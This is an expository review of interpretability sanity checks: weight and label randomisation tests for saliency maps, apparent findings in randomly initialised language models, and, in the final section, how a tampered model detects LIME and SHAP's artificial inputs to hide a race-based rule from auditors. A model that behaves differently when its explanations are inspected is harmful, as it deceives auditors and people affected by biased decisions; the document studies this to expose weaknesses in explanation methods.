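In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed one test that randomises the weights and another that randomises the labels. For the weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting with the top layer, which computes the logits. They recomputed the saliency map after each layer until no trained weights were left. They also randomised only one layer at a time, keeping the others as trained, to see which layers a map depends on.

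In the label test, the researchers shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a sneaker might be labelled "coat". They then trained a new network on the shuffled data until its training accuracy exceeded 95%. A large network can reach that accuracy by memorising the label of every image, but on new images it does no better than guessing. If its saliency maps match those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps can't explain how images relate to labels.

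Adebayo and colleagues used an existing classifier, Inception v3, for the ImageNet photographs and randomised it in 17 steps. They also trained a convolutional network and a fully connected one separately on the MNIST digits and on Fashion MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothes.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares maps by eye and with four measures. Two are Spearman rank correlations, which compare the order of the pixels when sorted by score. One uses the signed scores and the other uses absolute values, which treat strong evidence for a class and strong evidence against it alike. The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches by their means, variances and covariance. The fourth correlates summaries of the directions in which brightness changes across each map. To calibrate the measures, the paper compares gradient maps of 50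 ImageNet images with pure noise, and all four average close to zero.

### Which maps changed

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues counted gradient maps and Grad-CAM as passing because their maps changed in both tests. Guided Backprop maps barely changed in the weight test, however many layers the researchers randomised. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backprop map by a Grad-CAM map pixel by pixel. In the label test, the Guided Backprop maps changed but still marked most of each digit as positive evidence. An analyst who saw only those maps would have had no reason to suspect random labels.

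The example with the clearest practical stakes was a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray. In a 2018 test, its Guided Backprop map looked almost identical to the map from a copy with completely random weights.

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on how the maps were compared. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline stayed visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. But the rank correlation of signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. A person looking at the maps could easily have missed this change.

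On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's SSIM scores were as high as Guided Backprop's, so Grad-CAM would have failed in 2018 if judged by SSIM alone. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM maps from changing when early layers were randomised. With the bug corrected, the finding for later layers still holds, but the claim that nothing changes the maps does not. If the X-ray comparison used the same code, it overstates the match.

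### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector is a classical image filter that marks abrupt changes in brightness without using a trained model or labels. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues compared the output of one with saliency maps from Inception v3 and found a striking resemblance. Guided Backprop and its variants, which had changed least in the randomisation tests, matched it most closely. Edges often fall on the object that the classifier names, so a viewer who expects the map to show a bird sees one and takes this as confirmation.

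Part of the resemblance comes from convolution itself. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3-by-3 filter $w$, whose ReLU outputs it adds up to get the score $l$. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel $(i, j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} \sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km},$$

where $a$ is 1 for the units that are active and 0 for the others. The image affects the gradient only through the pattern of active units nearby. In a uniform area that pattern is the same everywhere, so the map is flat. At an edge the pattern changes, and so does the map.

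For example, suppose a row of four pixels has the values 0, 0, 1, 1, and each unit subtracts a pixel from its right-hand neighbour. The three units compute 0, 1 and 0, so only the middle one is active, and the gradient is $(0, -1, 1, 0)$. The gradient marks the boundary between black and white even though nobody trained the filter.

### Why Guided Backprop redraws the picture

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explained the failure mathematically in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They proved that in a random network with one convolutional layer and enough filters, the Guided Backprop map is approximately the input image, whichever class the user asks about. In the same network, the plain gradient is random noise.

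A patch of two pixels with the values $(1, 0)$ is enough to see why. Let the filters be $(1, 1)$, $(1, -1)$, $(-1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, and let two units share each filter, one connected to the logit with weight $+1$ and the other with weight $-1$. The first two filters respond to the patch with 1 and the other two with −1, so the ReLU switches off the last two. The gradient adds up the active filters, each times its connecting weight:

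$$(1,1) - (1,1) + (1,-1) - (1,-1) = (0, 0)$$

Guided Backprop also blocks the negative signals from above, so only the units with weight $+1$ count:

$$(1,1) + (1,-1) = (2, 0)$$

This is a brighter copy of the patch. The forward ReLU keeps the filters that resemble the patch, and the extra rule stops them from cancelling each other out. A different logit would have different connecting weights, but with many random filters the sum would still point towards the patch.

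Small filters are essential, because covering a large space takes many more random vectors than covering a small one. Nie and colleagues estimated in 2018 that about a thousand filters of size 3 by 3 by 3 are enough for a close copy. A fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units still gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

Training makes the copy selective because early filters in a trained network respond to edges. Patches without edges drop out, and the map looks cleaner. In VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, Nie and colleagues kept the trained convolutional layers and randomised the fully connected ones above them, and the Guided Backprop map hardly changed. They also made an imperceptible change to a photograph of a panda so that the network classified it as a "busby", a fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the Guided Backprop map stayed almost the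 same.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, extend the theorem to a family of methods that remove negative terms during the backward pass. They also weaken its assumption about the random weights, which no longer need to be normally distributed. In their view, these maps show which information from the input the model uses, and people misread them as scores for each pixel. That description may be fair, but the maps still don't tell a user why the classifier chose "dog" over "wolf".

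### Why later layers drop out

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) and Deep Taylor Decomposition fail for a different reason. Both use a popular rule that passes a unit's relevance down to its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions and ignores the negative ones, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved in 2019 that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices maps every starting vector to the same direction.

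Suppose that every layer has two units and the matrix

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 2/3 & 1/3 \\ 1/3 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

An explanation of "cat" starts from $(1, 0)$ and an explanation of "dog" from $(0, 1)$. After one layer they are $(0.667, 0.333)$ and $(0.333, 0.667)$. After five layers they are $(0.502, 0.498)$ and $(0.498, 0.502)$, and the two heatmaps look the same. The last layer distinguishes cat from dog, but it has almost no influence left when the calculation reaches the pixels. Negative entries can prevent this. For example, the matrix with rows $(1, -1)$ and $(1, 1)$ keeps the two vectors at right angles through any number of layers.

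In 2019 Sixt and colleagues tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network on 200 images each. They compared the map for the correct logit with the map for a random one. SSIM was very close to 1 for the methods that converge in this way, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical.

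PatternAttribution also failed, although it was the only attribution method in the 2017 shift experiment that resisted the hand-drawn cat. DeepLIFT was the only method with a modified backward pass that succeeded. It passes down differences from a reference input instead of gradients, and it tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets each influence the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that influence, DeepLIFT failed too, which is good evidence that they had found the cause.

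Fixes that act only on the top layers did not help much. One variant of LRP uses a rule with negative terms in the top layers and the positive rule in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, its maps changed when the weights were random. But in 2019 Sixt and colleagues found that the top layers could only make whole regions brighter or darker, not change which details stood out within a region.

How much this matters depends on the use. Sixt and colleagues acknowledged that a map from the early layers might be enough for brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, where local features predict the disease and no part of the image is evidence for a competing class. They also suggested that few people had noticed the problem because the standard image datasets show one kind of object per picture, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right object.

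### Signs, zeros and the input multiplier

Researchers disputed the result for integrated gradients before the main paper came out. In an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues had reported that trained and random networks produced similar explanations. In a reply, *A Note about* (2018), Sundararajan and Taly attributed the result for integrated gradients to how the comparison handled signs and black pixels.

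Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives each of them an attribution of exactly zero, whatever the network's weights are. Two networks' maps of the same image therefore agree on most pixels, even if one network's weights are random. Sundararajan and Taly showed in 2018 that two vectors of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if they share zeros in half of their positions.

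With the black pixels left out, the correlation between the trained and the randomised network dropped sharply and settled at about 0.4. It could not go much lower, because integrated gradients multiplies the averaged gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. Bright pixels therefore get large scores even if the gradients are random, and two maps made by multiplying the same digit by random numbers correlated at 0.42. When the signs of the scores were kept, the correlation fell to zero. The main paper later that year included signed correlations and says, in a note on the workshop paper, that it addressed these concerns.

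Sundararajan and Taly conceded that people look at the pictures rather than the numbers behind them, and they did not claim that integrated gradients is trustworthy. So the two groups agree on more than the dispute suggests. The method's scores do depend on the weights, but a heatmap that omits the scores' signs hides most of that dependence.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, removed the multiplication by the input. On Inception, the maps then looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, and SSIM fell by about half. However, without the multiplication the scores lose completeness, which was a main reason for using integrated gradients. They advised users to look at the maps both with and without the multiplication.

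They also tried the weight test in 2021 on BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to tell positive from negative film reviews. The explanations changed as soon as the top layer was randomised, with or without the multiplier. Results from photographs therefore don't carry over to text. A text model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the word's score is a sum over that list. Positive and negative parts largely cancel in the sum, so no outline of the input remains to make the explanations look unchanged.

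### Does the task decide the verdict?

The digit is the only thing to highlight in an MNIST image. If a random network's map picks out the digit, it is right by coincidence, so we may learn nothing about the method from a close match with the trained network's map. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) raised this objection in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and suspected that ImageNet, with its single centred objects, has the same problem.

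They designed tasks for which a random network's map should be wrong. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to MNIST images and trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the shape. In another, they joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. A network reached about 77% accuracy on these pairs. In the 2021 examples, the plain gradient and Guided Backprop highlighted the object that determined the label, while the maps of random networks covered both objects.

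Yona and Greenfeld showed example maps rather than measured similarities, but one clear case is enough to refute the claim that Guided Backprop's maps don't depend on the model at all. The theory of Nie and colleagues allows such cases because trained convolutional layers determine which patches remain in the map, so a network that learns to disregard baboons may filter them out in its early layers.

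The result doesn't show that the method works on ordinary photographs, where its maps for different classes remain nearly the same. Yona and Greenfeld concluded instead that the test is too weak for choosing between methods that both pass it. They suggested comparing methods on the task at hand, using images constructed so that the right answer is known.

### Why noise gets a good score

A low similarity between two maps can have a cause that has nothing to do with the model. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined the formula for SSIM. For patches $A$ and $B$ at the same position in two maps, SSIM is the product of two factors. One compares the average values of the patches, and the other is

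$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A, B) + c}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + c},$$

where $c$ is a small constant. If the two patches are independent noise, their covariance is about zero, so this factor and the whole product are close to zero. A "method" that ignored the model and filled the map with random pixels would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Gradients of deep ReLU networks look much like noise, so part of their success in the weight test may come from this.

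In 2022 Binder and colleagues also compared how methods ranked in the weight test and in an occlusion test. They took 1,000 ImageNet images, blurred the regions that each method scored highest, and measured how far the classifier's output fell. Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, the reverse of the order in the weight test.

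One weakness of the occlusion test, which Binder and colleagues acknowledged, is that it gives the model partly implausible images. Another is that a map can do well on single-object photographs merely by finding the object, which Guided Backprop does for any class. Several of the researchers had also helped to develop LRP, one of the methods that score poorly on the weight test, but neither this nor the weaknesses of the occlusion test affect their algebra.

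They also argue that randomising from the top down changes less than it seems to. If the untouched lower layers don't respond to a pixel, no layer above them can, so a faithful explanation should give that pixel no relevance before or after randomisation. Strongly active units also tend to stay influential under random weights. By the 2022 theorem, if one group of units is at least five times as active as another of equal size and contributes positively to a unit above, the weaker group has at most about a 6% chance of matching that contribution.

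Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. In ResNet-34, randomising a single layer left the new logits strongly correlated with the old ones. Because the model still behaved similarly, its explanations should also stay similar.

Binder and colleagues agreed that an explanation should change when the model does. They recommended using the weight test only to decide whether randomisation has any effect on a map, and never to rank the methods that pass. This seems right, and most of the case against Guided Backprop still holds. Activations that survive randomisation can explain why a map resembles the one from before, but not why a fully trained network yields almost the same map for two different classes.

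### How the verdicts stand in 2026

Researchers still run the weight test on new methods, often in a reduced form. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) illustrates it with a single photograph of a sea lion. The animal's shape fades from the saliency map before the edges do, as one would expect while the lower layers keep their trained weights, but one picture is weak evidence. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises only the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16 and treats the result as a complementary diagnostic, citing the test's known shortcomings.

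Changing the similarity measure solves only part of the problem, because activations that survive randomisation can raise the score on any such measure. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM because of the criticism by Binder and colleagues, and uses two other measures instead. One of these is the rank correlation of absolute values, to which Sundararajan and Taly objected in 2018.

*qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows that different similarity measures can give opposite results for the same map. It tests a saliency map that a medical image classifier produces as part of its own computation. After full randomisation, the map's cosine similarity to the original was still 0.963, which would by itself indicate a clear failure. But the rank correlation between image patches was negative, and the top tenth of patches overlapped by 10.9%, close to the 10% expected by chance.

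Cosine is a poor measure of similarity between smooth maps without negative values. The maps $(10, 11)$ and $(11, 10)$ have a cosine of 0.995, although they rank the two patches in opposite order. The high SSIM scores for Grad-CAM in 2018 may have a similar explanation, since its maps are also smooth and never negative.

Zheng and colleagues mention one proposed repair to the test, averaging over samples to reduce the effect of noise. Binder and colleagues suggested in 2022 that testers compare only the pixels to which the layers that were not randomised respond, and subtract whatever passes through skip connections. They admitted that such corrections are hard to define formally or depend on the architecture, which would make the test much less simple.

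Sarpong and Commey still list Guided Backprop and the closely related deconvolution method as failing in their 2026 survey. The verdict on Guided Backprop is now better supported than it was in 2018, because of theorems and comparisons between classes, but it is also narrower, since the maps do respond to the early layers and, on some tasks, to training. The verdict on integrated gradients depends on whether the user keeps the signs and the input multiplier.

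If a method fails the randomisation test on a fair comparison, its maps are insensitive to something the model learned, and the method is unsuitable for any job that depends on that information. Passing the test establishes very little, as Grad-CAM on logits shows. It passed in 2018, but five years later Lerma and Lucas moved its heatmap into the corner of a photograph without changing any predictions.

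## Apparent findings in randomly initialised language models

Kokhlikyan and colleagues found in 2021 that randomising BERT's top layer was enough to change its attributions. But a lot of research on language models studies activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, instead of attributions. The methods for reading activations often return plausible findings even when every weight in the network is random.

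Four explanation methods are common. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to predict some property of the text, such as whether a review is positive. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept. In circuit discovery, they search for a small part of the network that can reproduce a behaviour without the rest. In causal abstraction, they start from a simple algorithm and test whether changing the network's internal states has the same effect as changing the algorithm's variables.

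### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional content of the pictures. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar exercise with BERT. The researchers gave the network random weights, ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it, and averaged the activations over the tokens (words and word fragments) of each sentence. They took the principal components of each layer (the directions along which its activations vary most) and correlated each one with the sentences' sentiment labels. Several components in this untrained network correlated with sentiment at the usual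 5% significance level.

The number of tests is enough to explain this. A grid of 12 layers and 50 components, for example, would involve 600 tests, and about 30 would pass the 5% threshold by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which would lower it here to about 0.00008. The researchers deliberately left out the correction to imitate the salmon study. They expect that the correlations would not be significant after correction, but they don't show the corrected grid.

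A simple probe trained on the random network's activations also predicted the sentiment of unseen sentences with some success. *The Dead Salmons* describes the whole demonstration as an easy case that a correction removes, but that is true only of the correlations, because a probe that works on new sentences has detected a real relationship between the activations and sentiment.

The probe has probably found the words. Even a random network starts by mapping each token to the same vector every time it appears. If "awful" gets $(-0.9, 0.4)$ and "great" gets $(0.3, -1.2)$, reviews containing one will have slightly different average vectors from reviews containing the other. The probe learns from the labelled examples which averages go with which verdict. The network only has to keep the words distinguishable, because all the knowledge about sentiment comes from the labels.

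An apparent finding in a random network has at least three possible explanations. It may be a statistical error, like the uncorrected correlations, or a real structure that training did not create, like the traces of individual words. Or the measure may not test the claim researchers use it to support. For example, a successful probe shows that a classifier trained on labelled examples can predict sentiment from the activations, but people often report this as evidence that the network computes sentiment. The second and third explanations often apply together, because a measure that responds to structure in the input can't by itself support a claim about learning.

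### Control tasks and random copies

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) addressed this problem for probes by keeping the trained network and randomising the labels. In a control task, each word gets an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word appears. No network can have learned these labels in training, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. If the same probe does well on a real property, such as parts of speech, its accuracy is weak evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang therefore measured the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the control task.

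A control task shows how much a probe can memorise. To find out how much the network's training contributed, researchers need to run the same probe on randomly initialised copies of the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three such comparisons, each with 100 copies.

For sentiment, the researchers probed every layer of BERT on 1,000 sentences. All the trained layers beat guessing by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from the random copies. Training may still have added something, and the gap between the trained and random layers grew in the later layers. But a comparison with guessing, which many probing studies report, would have given a very misleading impression of what BERT had learned.

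With 500 sentences, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies on parts of speech. The researchers warn against concluding that the other layers lack this information, because much of it is already present in the token vectors and survives a pass through random layers.

The last comparison built on earlier work in which a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of a place from a language model's activations for its name, which looks like evidence of an internal map. The researchers repeated this with a 160-million-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open language models. They randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings, the table that gives each token its initial vector. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and a probe on the output of the last random layer still explained about 38%. The trained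 layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clearly significant by the end of the network.

The geography in this example isn't an artefact. Training created it, because the embeddings are themselves trained. But the claim that the layers build a map is wrong, because the map is mostly already in the embeddings and the layers improve it only a little.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

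A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation vector $x$ as

$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j,$$

where the $d_j$ are the directions in its dictionary and nearly all the coefficients $z_j$ are zero for any given input. Researchers call each entry in the dictionary a latent. There can be tens of thousands of them, far too many to label by hand, so researchers have a language model do it. The model reads passages in which a latent is active and writes a short description, such as "legal terms". A language model then tries to predict from the description where the latent is active, and its success is the latent's automated interpretability score.

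In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions. The first had the model's initial weights from before training. The second had weights redrawn at random with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and the third was the same as the second except that it kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they also kept the trained weights in the layers but gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared.

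They scored 100 latents from each autoencoder by how well a language model could tell correctly marked tokens from wrongly marked ones. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. For the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. Measures of how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed the activations were also broadly similar for trained and random models, but differed for the control.

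The control, which has trained weights but inconsistent token vectors, scores near chance, while networks with random weights and consistent token vectors score about as well as the trained model. The score therefore seems to depend much more on whether a word gets the same vector each time than on what the network has learned. Suppose a random network gives "serendipitous" an arbitrary vector. An autoencoder can devote a latent to that vector, and the labelling model will describe the latent as "the word serendipitous". That description is true of the random network and predicts perfectly where the latent is active.

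A line of algebra shows why random layers don't destroy this structure. If an input is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$ with most of $z$ equal to zero, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

The directions change from $D$ to $WD$, but the few active coefficients in $z$ stay the same, so a sparse description still exists for the autoencoder to find. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that a small random network with such steps could even make word vectors easier to describe with a few directions. They leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve the sparse structure of text or add to it.

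### Where trained and random networks differ

None of this shows that autoencoders on trained models find only words, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that it does. They looked at how many different tokens each latent responds to, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models it tended to be lower and didn't rise in the same way.

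Entropy is useful alongside the interpretability score, but it doesn't measure abstraction by itself. The control had the highest entropy because its latents responded to noise and their activity was spread over unrelated tokens. A latent that responds to many different tokens and still has an accurate description is much better evidence of learning than one that detects a single word.

Some older results also showed clear differences between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that automated interpretability scores clearly separated trained from random transformers with a single layer, which fits the wider gap that Heap and colleagues saw in small models. In 2024 Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that the chess result differs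 from theirs because of the data. Rare words tend to have specific meanings, so a network that only preserves words already has interpretable features. A useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare, and no single move in the record corresponds to it, so a random network gets fewer interpretable features from preserving its input. This explanation seems plausible, and it suggests that researchers should test these methods on properties that they can't read directly from the input.

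### Autoencoders with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used trained language models but kept parts of the autoencoders at or near their random initial values. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines which latents are active, and a decoder, which holds the directions $d_j$. One baseline fixed the decoder's directions at random and trained the rest. Another fixed the encoder's weights at random, so chance largely determined which text activated each latent. In a "soft-frozen" baseline, the decoder's directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

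They trained the autoencoders on 500 million tokens, using activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The results below are for one common type of autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma, averaged over three runs. Explained variance measures how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs the activations, with 1 being perfect. Probing accuracy is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the best latent for a concept, and guessing gives 0.5. The editing score measures whether swapping latents can change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as which language people speak there.

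| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On automated interpretability, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained autoencoders and that good scores on the usual metrics don't establish that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

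The conclusion about the metrics is sound, but "match" is too strong. The main comparison uses the best baseline for each metric, and no single baseline does well on all of them. The random decoder comes close to the trained autoencoders in probing but falls far behind in editing, while the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. In an appendix, Korznikov and colleagues compare trained autoencoders with the baselines across three layers of the two models. The trained ones were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

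The soft-frozen baseline, which gives the most striking results, is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of up to $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ with some other direction that it has learned. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of getting within 0.8 of a given feature, but 0.6 is still strong alignment. Their results with a tighter limit of 0.95, which allows at most 0.31, are better evidence for their view than the headline figures, because probing accuracy fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

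The random decoder and encoder don't have this problem, and chance explains their probing results. The dictionary for Gemma has 73,728 latents, so some will line up with "positive review" or "written in French" by luck, and the probe uses whichever one fits the concept best. The salmon study had a similar problem with its many brain regions. But a latent that lines up with French by luck, rather than through training the autoencoder, will still detect French in new text, so correcting for multiple tests won't remove it.

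### Fitting an algorithm to a network that can't do the task

Causal abstraction is supposed to be stricter than probing because it intervenes on the network instead of only reading it. In a standard test, the model has to complete "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". A simple algorithm for this records in one internal variable whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name.

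To test whether a network works this way, researchers look for a map $\phi$ that converts a layer's activations $h$ into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the variable. They run the network on the sentence above and on another in which the first person named does the giving. In the first run, they replace the variable's coordinates with those from the second, convert the result back with $\phi^{-1}$ and let the network finish. If the network follows the algorithm, it should now answer "Kristi". The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the answer the algorithm predicts.

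Researchers usually restrict $\phi$ to linear maps, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, tried more flexible maps, which were neural networks, on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. With these maps, randomly initialised models of every size reached 100% accuracy. The two smallest models can't do the task even after full training, and their trained versions scored lower than their randomly initialised ones.

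A small network gave a similar result on a yes-or-no task. The task is to decide whether two pairs of inputs are alike, meaning that the inputs are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With the most flexible map, the random network reached over 80%.

The random network isn't running the algorithm, so the apparent match must come from the map. A random layer usually keeps enough information to tell one sentence from another, and for each name there is usually some activation vector that makes the later layers output it. A flexible map can learn to recognise the sentence pattern and, after the swap, to produce a vector that leads to the right name. Sutter and colleagues also prove that under certain assumptions a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task. One assumption is that the network solves the task, so the theorem doesn't cover random networks, and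 the result for them is purely experimental.

Two further experiments help to distinguish what the map has learned from what the network has learned. In the 410-million-parameter model, the most flexible map scored nearly perfectly at every stage of training, even though the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end. When Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible map with one set of names and tested it with another, its accuracy was low, which suggests that it had memorised how to handle particular names.

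This is only a partial reason to prefer linear maps. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may also learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify their intuition that the linear results are closer to the truth. If a network does store something in a nonlinear way, a linear map will miss it, and nobody has a principled rule for how flexible the map may be. Researchers who study probes had the same debate about how powerful a probe should be and never settled it. In 2024, Arora and colleagues adapted Hewitt and Liang's control task to causal abstraction, which at least gives researchers a way to measure how much a map can memorise.

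### Circuits in toy networks

Circuit discovery has a similar weakness, even in a trained network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit by computer, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, each of these circuits had more than 500 consistent interpretations as a sequence of logic gates.

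Many of these explanations contradict each other. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Both give the right answers but use different intermediate steps, and a network that computes one set of steps need not compute the other. Méloux and colleagues used causal abstraction to test two candidate algorithms on the same network, and both fitted perfectly, each in several places.

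*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that exhaustive searches of this kind also find many incompatible explanations for random networks. A comparison with random networks can therefore expose only part of the problem. It would show if a circuit reveals nothing about training, but in the XOR network training did produce the behaviour, and all 85 circuits reproduce it. Reproducing the output does not test whether a circuit is the mechanism the network uses.

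## Models wired to answer the explanation method differently from real data

The XOR network has only four possible inputs, so anyone can check its output for each one. A loan model or an image classifier has far too many possible inputs to check, and real applicants or photographs make up a tiny share of them. The model's outputs for the rest don't affect anyone's loan, but they can greatly affect an explanation, because LIME, SHAP and feature visualization all rely on inputs unlike the real data.

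A lender who hides a discriminatory rule behind a harmless one exploits this, and a similar trick works on image classifiers.

### Why the artificial rows are easy to recognise

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) started from the way each method generates artificial rows. In their tests, LIME took one person's row and added random noise to every feature, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. In columns that hold only a few distinct values, this noise produces values that no real row contains. For example, a yes-or-no column coded as 0 and 1 might come out as 0.6 or −1.3.

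In 2020, Slack and colleagues plotted real rows and LIME's artificial rows in two dimensions and found that the two groups were spread very differently. *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (2020) also treats the noise LIME adds to make its rows as the core of the problem, and proposes choosing the samples around a person more carefully.

KernelSHAP's rows are harder to tell apart from real data. It takes its replacement values from a background set, and Slack and colleagues used ten typical rows that summarise the data. Each value is plausible on its own, though the combination may look odd. If KernelSHAP replaces only one or two features, the row may look like an ordinary applicant's.

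### A biased rule behind a harmless one

The tampered model $e$ combines a biased model $f$ with a harmless model $\psi$:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the 2020 experiments, $f$ and $\psi$ were simple rules that Slack and colleagues wrote by hand. The biased rule used only one sensitive feature. The harmless rule used a decoy, usually a random yes-or-no column unrelated to the sensitive feature. In some tests it used two such columns and returned their XOR. They trained only the detector, which decides which rule handles each row.

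The experiments used three datasets. COMPAS covers 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida. The model predicts whether each defendant's risk of reoffending is high or low, and the sensitive feature is race. Communities and Crime covers 1,994 places in the United States, and the sensitive feature is the white share of the population. German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants, and the sensitive feature is gender. The decoy feature for German Credit was a real column, the loan rate as a percentage of income.

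Without the harmless rule, LIME and SHAP correctly ranked the sensitive feature as most important. The table gives the share of test cases in which that feature no longer ranked first after the tampering.

| Dataset | Decoys | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | one | 100% | 84% |
| COMPAS | two | nearly all | 67% |
| Communities and Crime | one | 100% | 100% |
| Communities and Crime | two | nearly all | 71% |
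| German Credit | one | 91% | 85% |

For one defendant in the COMPAS data, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 before the tampering and 0 afterwards, while the decoy's weight went from 0 to 0.42. An auditor who saw the second explanation would have no reason to suspect that the model used race, even though race was the only feature it used.

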